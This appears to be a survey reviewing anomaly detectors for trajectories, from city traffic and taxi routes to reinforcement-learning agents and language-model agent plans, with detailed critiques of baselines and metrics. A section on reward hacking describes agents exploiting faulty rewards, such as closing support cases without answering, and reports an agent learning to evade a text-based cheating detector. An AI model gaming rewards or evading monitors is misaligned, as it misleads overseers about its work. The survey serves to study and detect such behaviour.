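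Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, trained detectors on about 206,000 unlabelled recordings of real city traffic and tested them on simulated driving. In the simulation, a person steered one car by keyboard through replayed scenes while the other cars followed their recorded paths. This gave 80 normal and 80 abnormal sequences, with 13 types of anomaly. Annotators marked 1,412 time steps as abnormal, 5,695 as normal and 438 as too ambiguous to count. A person also drove the car in the normal test scenes, so a detector can't succeed just by telling simulated driving from real driving.

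The researchers compared 11 methods on windows of 1.6 seconds:

- Two linear models need no training. The constant velocity model takes the car's speed and direction from its first two positions and extrapolates. Linear interpolation spaces points evenly along a straight line from the first position to the last. The anomaly score is the distance between these points and the real path.
- Three autoencoders use reconstruction error. An LSTM autoencoder receives only the path of the car in question, a graph autoencoder adds the paths of nearby cars, and a lane-graph autoencoder also adds a map.
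- Three one-class SVMs each take the summaries from one of these encoders.
- Three further autoencoders also learn to pull the summaries of normal driving towards a central point, an objective called Deep SVDD. Their score is the distance from that point.

The table gives the AUROC of the trained methods, with the area under the precision–recall curve in brackets.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | One-class SVM | Deep SVDD |
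|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one car | 0.77 (0.59) | 0.50 (0.34) | 0.69 (0.51) |
| Graph, all cars | 0.77 (0.60) | 0.59 (0.33) | 0.70 (0.48) |
| Lane graph, all cars and map | 0.75 (0.57) | 0.73 (0.52) | 0.72 (0.53) |

The constant velocity model had an AUROC of 0.72 and linear interpolation had 0.73, so they beat two of the three SVMs and came close to the autoencoders. Information about other cars and the road did not improve reconstruction, although many of the anomalies are abnormal only relative to another car or a lane.

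None of the 11 detectors would be usable as an alarm. The graph autoencoder has to flag 76% of the normal steps to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. Its precision at that threshold is 0.24, barely above the 0.20 expected from random alerts on this test set. If 1% of steps were abnormal, its precision would be about 0.01.

### Why simple velocity models do well on some anomalies

On the simulated highway, the constant velocity model was one of the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.83. The LSTM autoencoder scored 0.56, and a one-class SVM on the summaries of a graph autoencoder scored 0.86. The breakdown by type of anomaly helps explain these results, though it seems to come from a single run.

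| Anomaly | Constant velocity | Linear interpolation | LSTM autoencoder | Graph encoder and SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking to obstruct the car behind | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| "Left spreading", a sharply curved manoeuvre | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Leaving the road | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Tailgating | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Driving the wrong way | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

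If a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the constant velocity model places it more than four metres ahead of its real position after 1.4 seconds. A car that keeps a steady speed and direction produces no error. The error therefore measures acceleration and turning, and many dangerous manoeuvres involve a lot of both. The model is also not trained, so it cannot learn to reproduce anomalies.

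A car driving steadily down the wrong side of the road follows a straight line at constant speed, so both linear models reproduce its path almost perfectly. Wiederer and colleagues suggest adding absolute positions to the features, since even their best detector scored only 0.73 on wrong-way driving. The linear models also score harmless turns and stops as abnormal, which is probably one reason the constant velocity model did worse in city traffic.

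### Why the one-class results are inconsistent

The order of the detectors reversed between the two studies. The AUROC of the SVM on graph features fell from 0.86 to 0.59, while that of the LSTM autoencoder rose from 0.56 to 0.77. Poor tuning can't explain the SVM's fall, because in both studies the researchers chose its ν and γ on a random fifth of the labelled test data, an advantage the other detectors did not have.

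One likely cause is that an autoencoder isn't trained to keep its summaries of normal manoeuvres close together. Left turns and right turns may end up far apart, with abnormal manoeuvres between them. Deep SVDD adds this training objective, and with the LSTM encoder it reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the SVM.

The encoders also received different inputs. The SVM worked fairly well on the graph encoder of 2021 and the lane-graph encoder of 2022, which took the displacement between consecutive positions, a quantity proportional to velocity. It failed on the two encoders that took the positions themselves. This fits the success of the simple velocity models, but the lane-graph encoder also had a map and the highway data were much less varied, so neither study isolates the effect of the input. Testing one encoder with both kinds of input would isolate it.

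The amount of data probably mattered most for the LSTM autoencoder. It had only 80 training scenes on the highway, and Wiederer and colleagues report that it failed to learn how the steps depend on one another. It had more than 200,000 sequences in the city.

The number of cars can also change the result. In a small highway test with 22 scenes, a graph autoencoder trained on pairs of cars had an AUROC of 0.69 with two cars, 0.78 with three and 0.52 with four. A density estimate on the same kind of summaries stayed between 0.89 and 0.92.

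### Features that describe decisions

A position does not show whether an agent made a sensible choice. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, built two features that try to measure this. They trained a transformer to predict the action a normal agent would take in each state. For every action a in state s, the network produces a number q(s, a), which they treat as the value of that action. The value of the state is the average over actions, weighted by the probability π that the network gives each one:

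v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) q(s, a)

The first feature, action optimality, compares the values of the agent's actions with those of the best available actions over a sliding window. It is 0 when the agent always chooses the best action and becomes more negative as its choices get worse.

The second, sequential association, is the rank correlation between the state values and time. It equals 1 if every state is more valuable than the one before, as should be the case for a taxi that drives straight to its destination. If each step has a reward of −1 and γ is the discount factor for future rewards, a state n steps from the destination has the value −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which rises as n falls. At γ = 0.9, the last three values before arrival are −2.71, −1.90 and −1. If a driver takes a wrong turn, so that the remaining distance runs 5, 4, 5, 4, 3 steps, the correlation drops to about 0.74.

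Wang and colleagues tested the features on taxi routes in Chengdu, using two sets of anomalies. In the first, a longer detour replaced 60% of the route. In the second, called perturbed routes, the driver chose a random move with probability 0.4 at each step. The table gives F1 scores in percent, first on raw inputs and then on the two features. ECOD scores a case by how far its values lie in the tails of the training data.

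| Detector | Detours | Perturbed routes |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 62.2 → 74.1 | 38.7 → 76.3 |
| Isolation forest | 35.4 → 80.4 | 29.3 → 80.4 |
| Local outlier factor | 42.7 → 66.4 | 45.6 → 67.0 |
| ECOD | 25.3 → 79.6 | 31.1 → 73.2 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 62.8, raw only | 24.8, raw only |

On the perturbed routes, the new features added 21 to 51 points, while the best and worst of the four simple detectors were only 16 points apart on raw inputs. The features also reversed the ranking, moving the local outlier factor from best to worst and the isolation forest from worst to best.

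OIL-AD's final detector is an isolation forest run on the two features. The same forest scored 29.3% on raw inputs and 80.4% on the features, so the improvement comes from the transformer that computes them. The one-class SVM's 76.3% with these features doesn't show that it is better than the LSTM autoencoder, which scored 24.8% without them. An operator who wants the SVM's improved result has to train the transformer on thousands of normal routes first.

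The features improved detection in 21 of the 24 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' tables, although they write that all the detectors improved. In one exception, on a simulated moon lander, the local outlier factor's score fell from 92.3% to 86.7% when the anomaly was noise in the measurements. Anomalies were also much harder to detect in ships in the Bass Strait than in taxis. Ships have many possible destinations, so their progress towards a goal is harder to define. The isolation forest's F1 for ships was only 39.6% on detours and 45.5% on noisy routes. The researchers tuned every detector for the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies.

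### Inferring what a traveller wants

Reinforcement learning finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) uses the inferred reward to detect anomalies. If a new trip earns little of the reward inferred from a person's earlier trips, it is probably abnormal for that person.

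Their model assumes that the probability of a trip τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward, so one extra unit of reward makes a trip about 2.7 times as likely. A neural network with ten outputs, each trained on a different random sample, estimates the reward r̄(s, a) of each step as the mean of the ten. The normality score is

n(s, a) = (r̄(s, a) − mean reward) / standard deviation

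Oh and Iyengar flagged scores below −2. In a more cautious version, they raised an alert only if the ten outputs also roughly agreed.

Tests of the method used GPS records from ten people and taxi trips in Porto. The anomalies in the GPS records were mostly other people's trips. For the taxis, they were trips of more than 50 minutes, shortened so that the method could not detect them by their length.

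| Detector | F1, people, 5% anomalies | F1, people, 10% anomalies | F1, taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.139 | 0.263 | 0.482 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.192 | 0.312 | 0.678 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.264 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| Cautious version | 0.292 | 0.495 | 0.680 |

The one-class SVM ran with scikit-learn's default settings, including ν = 0.5, which allows up to half of the training data to lie outside the boundary. In the test with 10% anomalies, the SVM's precision and recall imply that it flagged about a third of normal cases. A smaller ν might have improved its F1 considerably, so we can't tell how a tuned SVM would have ranked. The LSTM autoencoder also flagged about a third of normal cases, and the paper reports no metric that covers all thresholds.

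The lead over the LSTM autoencoder is clear for people but small for taxis, where the cautious version gained only 0.002. The two columns for people also show how prevalence affects F1, as every detector's score rose by more than half when the share of anomalies doubled.

### One agent's routine is another's anomaly

Oh and Iyengar fitted a separate reward for each of the ten people because a trip that is ordinary for one would be strange for another. Mbuya and colleagues tested a detector that pools everyone's data. Their data come from a simulation of 1,000 Atlanta residents who go to work, eat out and meet friends for about 450 days each. Ten of them then behave abnormally for 14 days, for example by not going to work when they normally would.

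A recurrent autoencoder and a variational one, both trained on everyone's days, had an F1 of 0.00 for each of the ten people. A third autoencoder, which allows for several clusters of normal behaviour, reached at most 0.32. The researchers' own transformer, which scores each place by its surprisal, had an F1 above 0.6 for most of the ten and 0.87 for one.

A day spent at home and in a restaurant is abnormal for someone who should be at work, but common in the pooled data because many people have days off. An autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct such a day well, regardless of whose it is. Many of the abnormal days had a lower reconstruction error than normal ones, perhaps because a day without work is simpler. The abnormal days also contaminated the training data.

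The transformer's input begins with the person's identifier and the day of the week, so it can learn that a particular person works on Tuesdays. It also uses a separate threshold for each person. Separate thresholds alone would not have made the two weaker autoencoders effective, because even within one person's days, their area under the precision–recall curve was mostly 0.03 or lower, about what random scores would give. Mbuya and colleagues don't say whether the autoencoders also received the identifier, so the transformer's advantage may come more from its input than from the type of network.

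The autoencoder with several clusters did well when a single definition of normal applied to all drivers. On artificial anomalies in Porto taxi routes, its F1 was between 0.73 and 0.91, equal to or slightly above the transformer's. Someone who monitors several software agents also has to choose between one shared definition of normal and a separate one for each agent. If a company trained one detector on both a support agent and a refund agent, it might classify a refund issued by the support agent as normal.

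### Changed conditions in simulated environments

Recent work on reinforcement-learning agents mostly tries to detect when an agent's surroundings no longer match its training, for example because a sensor has failed or the wind has changed. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, do this with isolation forests, one for each variable that the agent observes. DEXTER, a 2024 detector of the same design, computes 794 features per variable for every window. DEEDEE needs only two, the mean of the window and the similarity of its last value to the earlier ones:

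k = s · exp(−Σ (x_last − xᵢ)² / σ²)

Here s and σ are scaling constants. The mean responds to lasting shifts, and the similarity responds to sudden changes. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE matches or beats heavier detectors, averaging about five percentage points higher accuracy while using roughly a six-hundredth of the computation.

However, each forest receives a single variable and no actions, so it can't detect an abnormal combination of ordinary values. For example, if a lander fires its left engine and tilts the wrong way, the tilt and the engine use may each be within their usual range.

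Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found in *OOD-RL-Bench* that this type of fault is still hard to detect. They tested eight detectors, including an autoencoder but neither a one-class SVM nor an isolation forest, on nine types of anomaly in a simulated moon landing. Several detectors were highly accurate on altered observations and abrupt switches in conditions, but delayed observations and faults in how the lander responds to its actions remained difficult. A delayed observation is normal but arrives at the wrong time, so a detector has to relate it to the agent's recent actions.

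This test avoids two errors that could inflate a detector's measured performance. A lander's speed and height change during every flight, so an anomaly score may rise with time even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare scores after the start of an anomaly with scores from the same time steps of clean flights. They also introduce faults in actions and physics while the simulation is running. Editing a recording afterwards would leave later states that don't follow from the altered action, and a detector could pick up on that inconsistency. Wang and colleagues added noise to recorded landings, which puts their anomalies in the easier group of altered observations. This may partly explain why their forest reached an F1 of 98% on them.

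### Agents that exploit a faulty reward

An agent can also misbehave under normal conditions because its reward is wrong. If a company rewards its support agent for closing cases, the agent may learn to close them without answering the customer, which is called reward hacking.

Experiments from 2022 examined how an agent's capability affects its exploitation of a faulty reward, by varying model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward fell sharply, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning. In response, the study proposed an anomaly detection task, in which a detector has to identify policies that have gone wrong, and several baseline detectors.

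The thing to score in this task is a whole policy instead of one session. A simple approach is to take a trusted policy, put it and the new policy in the same states, and measure how far their action probabilities differ. The Hellinger distance, for example, is

H = √(1 − Σₐ √(p(a) q(a)))

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for action a. If the trusted support agent replies with a probability of 0.8 and reads another document with 0.2, and the new one has 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is about 0.37. But an honest agent that has learned to read more carefully could produce the same number as one that wastes time on purpose. The distance measures change, and someone still has to judge whether the change is good.

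*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) looks for anomalies in the reward itself. As one part of a larger system, it uses an isolation forest that receives ten features of the reward signal, including its mean, variance, trend and number of sudden jumps. The forest's threshold is the 90th percentile of the training scores, so it would flag about 10% of normal cases that resemble the training data. If 1% of cases involved tampering, its precision could not exceed about 0.09 even with perfect recall. An agent that exploits a faulty reward smoothly and from the start might produce no unusual jumps.

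*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls anomaly detection based on simple states, visit counts or fixed constraints "inherently insufficient" for large language models. The survey argues that detectors now need to analyse meaning and the model's internal states. This is plausible for the support agent, whose empty answers could follow the same sequence of tool calls as good ones.

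Newer detectors for coding agents use such information. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) still looks for outliers, but uses a language model to read a group of traces together and pick out those that show reward hacking. The dataset has 517 traces, averaging 26.5 messages each.

*HackTrace* (2026) trains its detector on labelled examples rather than on normal behaviour alone. The detector's input is the internal activations that a coding agent produces while it writes. The dataset has 173,561 traces, and no task appears in both the training and test sets. The labels mark attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded.

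The experiments also used detectors during training to penalise cheating. The agent learned to evade a detector based on the words in its output, but the detector based on activations kept working and resulted in the lowest rate of cheating. A static test set can't reveal this difference because its agents never had a reason to avoid detection.

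## Plans of language-model agents: the Trajectory Guard comparison

A language-model agent often writes a plan, a list of intended steps, before it acts. A detector that checks the plan can raise an alert before the agent does any damage, but it can only judge the text of the steps, because they have no results yet. In January 2026, Advani tested a one-class SVM, an isolation forest and a new recurrent autoencoder, Trajectory Guard, on such plans. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.92, against 0.55 for the SVM and 0.53 for the forest. A detector that flagged every plan would have an F1 of about 0.63 on this test, higher than both the SVM and the forest.

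### Normal plans and inserted steps

The normal plans come from two public datasets. Galileo's agent leaderboard contains lists of plain-English commands for businesses such as banks and telecom companies. AgentAlign, a safety benchmark, contains tool calls in JSON, a structured text format. Advani used only the benign tool calls. Of the normal plans, Advani used 5,752 for training, 1,015 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

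Advani created the anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one, two or three wrong steps into normal plans held out from training. Advani prompted GPT-5 for steps from the same domain that look plausible but don't fit the sequence. This added 836 abnormal plans to the test set. One telecom plan, for example, was to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a business landline. GPT-5 added a search for new applications and a check for scheduled tower maintenance, and also swapped two of the original steps.

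Inserting steps makes a plan longer, so a detector that only counted steps might catch some of these anomalies. Advani doesn't report such a baseline, or any human review of whether the inserted steps are wrong. In a telecom task, for example, an added check for tower maintenance might be harmless.

### How Trajectory Guard differs from the baselines

For the SVM and the forest, Advani converted each step into an embedding and averaged the embeddings over the plan, so each plan became a single vector. A variational autoencoder also received averaged embeddings. Advani doesn't report the SVM's kernel or ν, or the forest's settings.

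Trajectory Guard reads the step embeddings in order. Its encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state, which compresses the plan into a summary of 128 numbers, v. A decoder then rebuilds the sequence from that summary. A second network converts an embedding of the user's task into another 128 numbers, t. Training uses only normal plans and minimises

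L = L_contrastive + 0.5 · L_reconstruction

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error between the step embeddings and their copies. The contrastive loss compares the task with its own plan and with a plan for a different task, whose summary is v′:

L_contrastive = max(0, d(t, v) − d(t, v′) + 1)

Here d is the distance between two vectors. The loss is zero when the task is at least 1 closer to its own plan than to the other plan. If the two distances are 0.4 and 1.1, the loss is 0.3. The other plans come from the same training batch, so this part of the training needs no labelled anomalies. But those plans are wrong for the task from start to finish, while most steps in GPT-5's altered plans are right, so the network has to learn to recognise small mismatches from examples of large ones.

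### Accuracy and speed

Advani also tested four language models as judges. Each received the task and plan and had to answer "good" or "anomaly". The table gives the results on the 1,836 synthetic test plans. The false-positive rates and the last row are calculated from the published scores and class counts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
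| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Flag everything | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Trajectory Guard clearly detects the inserted steps, and only one judge has a higher F1. But if 1% of plans were abnormal, Trajectory Guard's precision would be about 0.16, or roughly five false alerts for every true one.

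The judges may have had an unusually easy task, because they were prompted to look for irrelevant, contradictory or out-of-order steps and GPT-5 was prompted to insert similar ones. They might do worse on mistakes that agents make on their own. Advani acknowledges that using anomalies generated by a language model risks circularity.

The main argument for using Trajectory Guard instead of a judge is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, while the judges take between 557 and 892, so it is 17 times as fast as the fastest judge. On an ordinary processor it takes 161 milliseconds, which is still about 3.5 times as fast. The isolation forest takes less than a millisecond, but it doesn't detect abnormal plans well enough to be useful.

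### Why flagging everything beats the SVM and the forest

The F1 score can be written in terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

A detector that flags every plan finds all 836 anomalies and raises 1,000 false alerts. Its F1 is 1,672 / 2,672, or 0.63.

More generally, suppose a detector flags a share q of all plans at random and the prevalence is π. Its precision is then about π and its recall about q, which gives

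F1 ≈ 2πq / (π + q)

This value rises with q, so random flagging scores highest when it flags everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for any classifier that gives every case the same score. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) proposes comparing every model with the best expected score of a classifier that ignores its input. For F1, the best such classifier also flags everything.

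The SVM's F1 of 0.55 is the same as that of a detector that flags 71% of plans at random, and its precision of 0.45 is close to the share of plans that are abnormal, 45.5%. The isolation forest did slightly worse than random flagging, because it flagged about 78% of normal plans but only 70% of abnormal ones.

These calculations are approximate because the published scores are weighted averages over the two datasets. Flagging every plan gives an F1 of 0.66 on Galileo and 0.61 on AgentAlign, so its average is 0.62 or 0.63 under any reasonable weighting. A classical detector could still have done well on one dataset and badly on the other, which would not be visible in the average. Advani also reports results at only one threshold per detector and gives no AUROC, so the SVM or the forest might have ranked the most abnormal plans well but had a poorly chosen threshold.

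### Unequal thresholds and inputs

Advani trained Trajectory Guard only on normal plans, but chose its threshold to maximise F1 on the validation set, which includes anomalies from GPT-5. The threshold therefore depends on labelled anomalies of the same kind as those in the test set. Advani doesn't describe how the baselines' thresholds were set.

Judging by their scores, the SVM and the forest seem not to have been tuned in the same way. For a detector with no useful information, the threshold that maximises F1 on validation data would flag everything, giving an F1 of about 0.63 on the test set. Choosing the SVM's threshold this way could therefore have raised its F1 from 0.55 to 0.63 without making it any better at telling normal plans from abnormal ones.

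F1 also understates how much better the variational autoencoder is than flagging every plan. Its F1 of 0.69 is only slightly higher, but it flags 57% of abnormal plans and 8% of normal ones, so its output clearly helps distinguish the two. A lower threshold might have raised its F1.

Trajectory Guard also receives the user's task, while the three baselines do not. One of GPT-5's altered plans closes a music app while looking up new releases and rock charts. Closing the app is an ordinary step in other plans, so a detector without the task is less likely to detect that it doesn't belong in this one.

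An ablation, in which Advani trained the model with only one of its two losses, gives some idea of how much the task helps. On the balanced validation set, where flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, the results were:

| Training loss | F1 on validation data |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.75 |
| Contrastive only | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.92 |

The reconstruction-only version is the closest equivalent here to the LSTM autoencoder, and it does much worse than the full model. It scores 0.75 against the variational autoencoder's 0.69, but this is weak evidence that reading the steps in order helps, because the scores come from different data and probably from thresholds chosen in different ways. Matching the plan to the task accounts for more of the improvement. An earlier version that matched tasks to plans without modelling the order of steps also had an F1 of about 0.82, although it transferred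 poorly between English commands and JSON.

A fairer comparison would add the task to the input of the SVM and the forest, for instance as the distance between the task's embedding and the plan's. It would also set all thresholds the same way.

### Recall on test sets without normal cases

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two external collections of anomalies. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a dataset of failures in teams of language-model agents. In a poster, Advani presents these results as evidence that Trajectory Guard is reliable in high-stakes settings and transfers without further training.

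But neither test set contains normal cases, as Abbasi and colleagues also note in an audit of eleven evaluations of agent detectors. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00 on both. Trajectory Guard was trained only on plans from Galileo and AgentAlign, so it might flag any session from another source, including harmless ones. Its false-positive rate of 0.05 on familiar kinds of plan doesn't rule this out.

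The missing test was possible for RAS-Eval. Zavrak found 605 usable benign sessions there and tested detectors on both classes. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents…* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's current version, which has 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks.

The Who&When dataset contains only failed runs, so it can't supply normal ones. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test whether a language model can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. To measure false alarms, a researcher would have to collect successful runs from the same systems.

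### Whether averaging hides the bad step

Advani argues that the baselines do poorly because averaging dilutes the wrong steps. If GPT-5 inserts k steps into a plan of n steps, the inserted steps have a combined weight of k / (n + k) in the mean. In the telecom example, the two inserted steps have a combined weight of one third, so averaging hardly hides them. A single step inserted into an 11-step plan has a weight of only one twelfth.

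If dilution were the main cause, the SVM and the forest should have done much better on short plans than on long ones, but Advani reports results by length only for Trajectory Guard. Its F1 was 0.96 on plans of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 on plans of 11 or more. Dilution can't explain that drop, because Trajectory Guard doesn't average the steps. Advani attributes it to the model's fixed summary of 128 numbers, which can't represent a long plan accurately, so valid long plans get high reconstruction errors and precision falls.

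The best evidence against Advani's explanation is the variational autoencoder, which also worked from averaged embeddings but flagged abnormal plans about seven times as often as normal ones. The averages must therefore have kept a good deal of information about the inserted steps, at least with bge-large, the embedding model used for the autoencoder. Advani doesn't name the embedding model for the SVM and the forest, and a weaker one could explain part of their failure.

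In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared many combinations of embedding models and anomaly detectors on ordinary text from news, social media and scientific sources. They found that performance depended heavily on the quality of the embeddings. With embeddings from large language models, simple detectors such as the one-class SVM did as well as deep ones. These embeddings also pool many vectors into one, but the vectors come from the words of a single text. The whole text is anomalous, like a spam message among ordinary emails, which makes it easier to detect than a plan with one wrong step.

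Pooled embeddings can also work on agent data. Zavrak reached an AUROC of 0.975 on RAS-Eval with decision trees trained on labelled attacks. The trees' inputs included the maximum of each coordinate as well as the mean, and they could learn from the labels which coordinates mattered.

Averaging might instead have hurt the baselines by making longer plans look more typical. The mean of many steps usually varies less than the mean of a few, so the vectors of longer plans tend to lie closer to the centre of the data. GPT-5's insertions lengthen a plan, so they could lead an isolation forest to score it as more normal. This would explain why the forest flagged abnormal plans less often than normal ones. Comparing normal and abnormal plans of the same length would test this.

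The variety of the normal plans may also have contributed to the failure of the SVM and isolation forest. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on normal agent workflows, which scores each new workflow by its distance from the nearest of 150 typical patterns. With a single pattern instead of 150, recall fell by about a third while the false-positive rate stayed similar. Part of that effect may be specific to the data, because the normal workflows and the anomalies came from different datasets. But Advani's training plans also mix English commands with JSON and cover many domains, and both an SVM with a wide kernel and an isolation forest can miss anomalies that lie between such groups. Fitting a separate SVM and forest to each format, with the embedding model that the variational autoencoder used, would show how much of their failure remains when averaging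 is their only disadvantage.

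## How much labels add: MAADBench, silent failures and AegisUI

Advani's SVM, isolation forest and autoencoders were trained without labelled anomalies. Three other studies from 2025 and 2026 compare similar baselines with detectors that learn from labels. Labels improved detection in all three, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how it is measured.

### Puzzles with automatic labels

MAADBench, from September 2026, tests a team of language-model agents in simulated escape rooms. An easy room has one puzzle, while an extreme room has four, and solving one of the four can lock or unlock the others, so solving them in the wrong order can leave the team stuck.

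Each puzzle takes several short actions. In one example, the agents find two notes containing small Python programs. One note is a decoy, because its first program has mismatched brackets. The programs on the real note return 16, and the benchmark's rules add 1,000,000 to that. The agents must then pick the working thermometer over a fake that reads −218 °C in a comfortable room, and add 1,000,016 kelvins to its reading of 88 °C. The correct answer is 1,000,104 °C.

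The software that generates a puzzle also generates the correct output of each action. A script can therefore label every action by comparing the agents' answer with the correct output, without a person or language model judging it.

Ma and colleagues tested five language models in 200 rooms: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 solved the fewest rooms (17%) and Opus 4.8 the most (48%). To compare 25 detectors, the team randomly split 17,180 actions, 19.68% of them anomalous, into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Actions from the same room, and even the same run, can therefore appear in both sets, which may inflate the results of detectors trained on labels. Zavrak found this kind of inflation with repeated tasks.

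### The gap between labelled and unlabelled detection

The three baselines received token counts, response times and an embedding of everything the agents had written so far, including the current action. Late in a run, the current action is only a small part of that text, so one wrong number probably changes the embedding very little. The autoencoder takes one vector per action and is not recurrent, so its result is weak evidence of how LSTM autoencoders would perform.

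The table compares the baselines with the best detector at each higher level of supervision. DOMINANT is an autoencoder that rebuilds a graph of the messages between agents. DeepSAD extends Deep SVDD by pushing known anomalies away from the centre of the normal data. XGBoost is an ordinary classifier that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Detector | Training data | AUROC | F1 |
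|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Isolation forest | unlabelled | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder | normal only | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| One-class SVM | normal only | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| DOMINANT | normal only | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| DeepSAD | 5% of anomalies labelled | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost | fully labelled | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The autoencoder's AUROC is not significantly better than that of random scores. The isolation forest's AUROC is significantly better, but by a small margin. The forest had a harder task than the other two baselines because about a fifth of its training data was anomalous. All three ran with default settings, so tuning might have improved their results.

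Ma and colleagues report a gap of about 0.28 between the best unsupervised and fully supervised detectors on MAADBench. They contrast this with a gap of about 0.20 in *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), an older benchmark of 30 detectors on 57 datasets of ordinary tables. The best unsupervised detector on MAADBench was a language model, Gemma 4, used as a judge, with an AUROC of 0.60. Showing the judge three normal and three abnormal examples raised the best result only to 0.63.

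DOMINANT's lead over the simpler baselines disappears in the last column, where it does no better than the isolation forest. For that column, Ma and colleagues set each threshold so that the number of alerts equalled the number of anomalies, which makes precision, recall and F1 the same.

### Recognising the type of action

Some types of action fail far more often than others, so a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising an action's type without detecting whether the action went wrong. If the five actions that every puzzle requires were equally common, the published failure rates imply that scoring each action by the average failure rate of its type would give an AUROC of about 0.8, roughly the same as DeepSAD's.

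Ma and colleagues also measured AUROC separately for each type of action, which removes this shortcut.

| Action | Failure rate | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | DOMINANT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next puzzle | 13.0% | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Find the real clue | 3.5% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Solve the clue | 24.0% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
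| Find and read the instrument | 8.1% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Call a conversion tool | 37.5% | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Compute the new reading | 42.7% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Check whether the puzzle is solved | 0.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Mean | | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

DOMINANT falls below chance on average, which suggests that its overall score of 0.70 came mostly from telling the types apart. XGBoost's lead over the one-class SVM shrinks from 0.28 to 0.17. XGBoost is still clearly better, so labels do help recognise errors, but much of its original lead may come from knowing where errors are common.

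The autoencoder does better within action types (0.59) than overall (0.51), so it must give high scores to some types that rarely fail. An operator could correct this without labelled anomalies by comparing each action's score with those of normal actions of the same type, as Mbuya and colleagues did by using a separate threshold for each person.

Averaged over all the detectors, choosing the next puzzle was the hardest action, with an AUROC of 0.51. Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle with errors in long-term planning. However, the Gemma judges and several graph methods scored far below chance on this action, which lowered the average. This action was the one-class SVM's best and XGBoost's second best, although these figures vary by about 0.1 between splits.

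Errors by the GPT models were generally harder to detect than errors by DeepSeek-R1. Formatting is one likely reason, since Ma and colleagues say the hardest errors came from models with well-formatted output. The labelled detectors performed fairly consistently across the five models, while one Gemma judge's AUROC varied by almost 0.38.

### Silent, loud and first errors

MAADBench calls a wrong action silent if the team still solves the puzzle and loud if it doesn't. Without labelled anomalies, loud errors were often harder to detect than silent ones. Labels made loud errors the easier kind to detect, and the fully supervised detectors reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.88 on them.

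The types of action may explain this. An error in computing the new reading is always loud, because it leaves the puzzle unsolved. A wrong reading is still a number, so it may look normal to a detector trained on normal data. But computing the reading is also the action that fails most often, so a labelled detector can learn to give it a high score every time.

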